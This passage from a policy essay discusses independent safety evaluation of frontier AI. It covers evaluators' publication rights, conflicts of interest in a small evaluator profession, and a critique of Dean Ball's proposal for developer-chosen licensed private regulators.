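These terms seem stronger than some earlier ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer that let evaluators publish only after it had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises findings for the public as well as the company. A neutral person to rule on disputed redactions would improve both agreements, since the developer would otherwise judge its own confidentiality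 claims.

### A small profession with close ties

Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and even a perfect contract can't change that. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, that evaluators and company employees often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Assigning evaluators at random would stop a developer from choosing its favourite, but every candidate might still overlook the same problem.

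Kalkar and colleagues respond by recommending that more people be trained and certified, including people from fields besides computer science. They also recommend borrowing from forensic laboratories, which test their staff's skill and can hide a test among ordinary cases. In an AI version, testers might plant a known fault in a model and see whether the evaluators find it. A team that repeatedly missed such faults would be unreliable, whether the cause was friendship, shared assumptions or lack of skill. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small auditors could form consortia to cover more subjects, which would add expertise but do little about social ties.

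Training a larger workforce will take years. Until then, strict exclusions could leave an IVO or a government body with no one able to do the work. Having a second team repeat the most important tests is more practical, especially if some of its members come from outside the group that usually does this work.

### Dean Ball's case for private governance

Dean Ball made the best-known argument for letting developers choose among private regulators in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He has since advised the White House and now works at OpenAI. Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could opt in, and those that met the standards would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that other people caused by misusing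 their models.

Ball doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with the technology. Private bodies could experiment with different methods, including using AI to write tests and monitor companies. One might specialise in open-weight models and another in robotics. Competition would also discourage these bodies from adding expensive rules that didn't make anyone safer.

He recognises that the licensed bodies might compete by being lenient. The commission could therefore revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer under that body would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a body known for taking on careless developers. The protection wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

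This gives developers some reason to choose a strict body, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $30 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost it $1 billion. If the developer puts the chance of losing protection at 1% a year, the expected cost is only $10 million a year, so the lenient body is still cheaper. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a body's licence if several major developers relied on it. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four, which made the loss of another look much more dangerous.

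Ball also proposes rules for the private bodies' staff and boards. Staff might have to sell their shares in developers, people who had recently left the industry couldn't sit on the boards, and the law could cap the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the bodies would still depend on keeping their customers.

The proposal is connected to people it would benefit. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, though he says the views are his own. He credits much of the idea to a paper by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and he notes that Anthropic would be covered by the system. These disclosures help readers judge his argument, but he still has to address the evidence from Gujarat and the rating agencies.

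Lawmakers could keep several competing bodies, as Ball wants, but stop developers from choosing between them. A neutral administrator would assign each developer to a licensed body for a few years and pay that body from a common fund. The bodies could still compete on their methods and the accuracy of their past work. But Ball's system is voluntary, so developers might refuse to join if they couldn't pick their regulator. Congress would then have to offer generous legal protection to attract them, or make evaluation compulsory.
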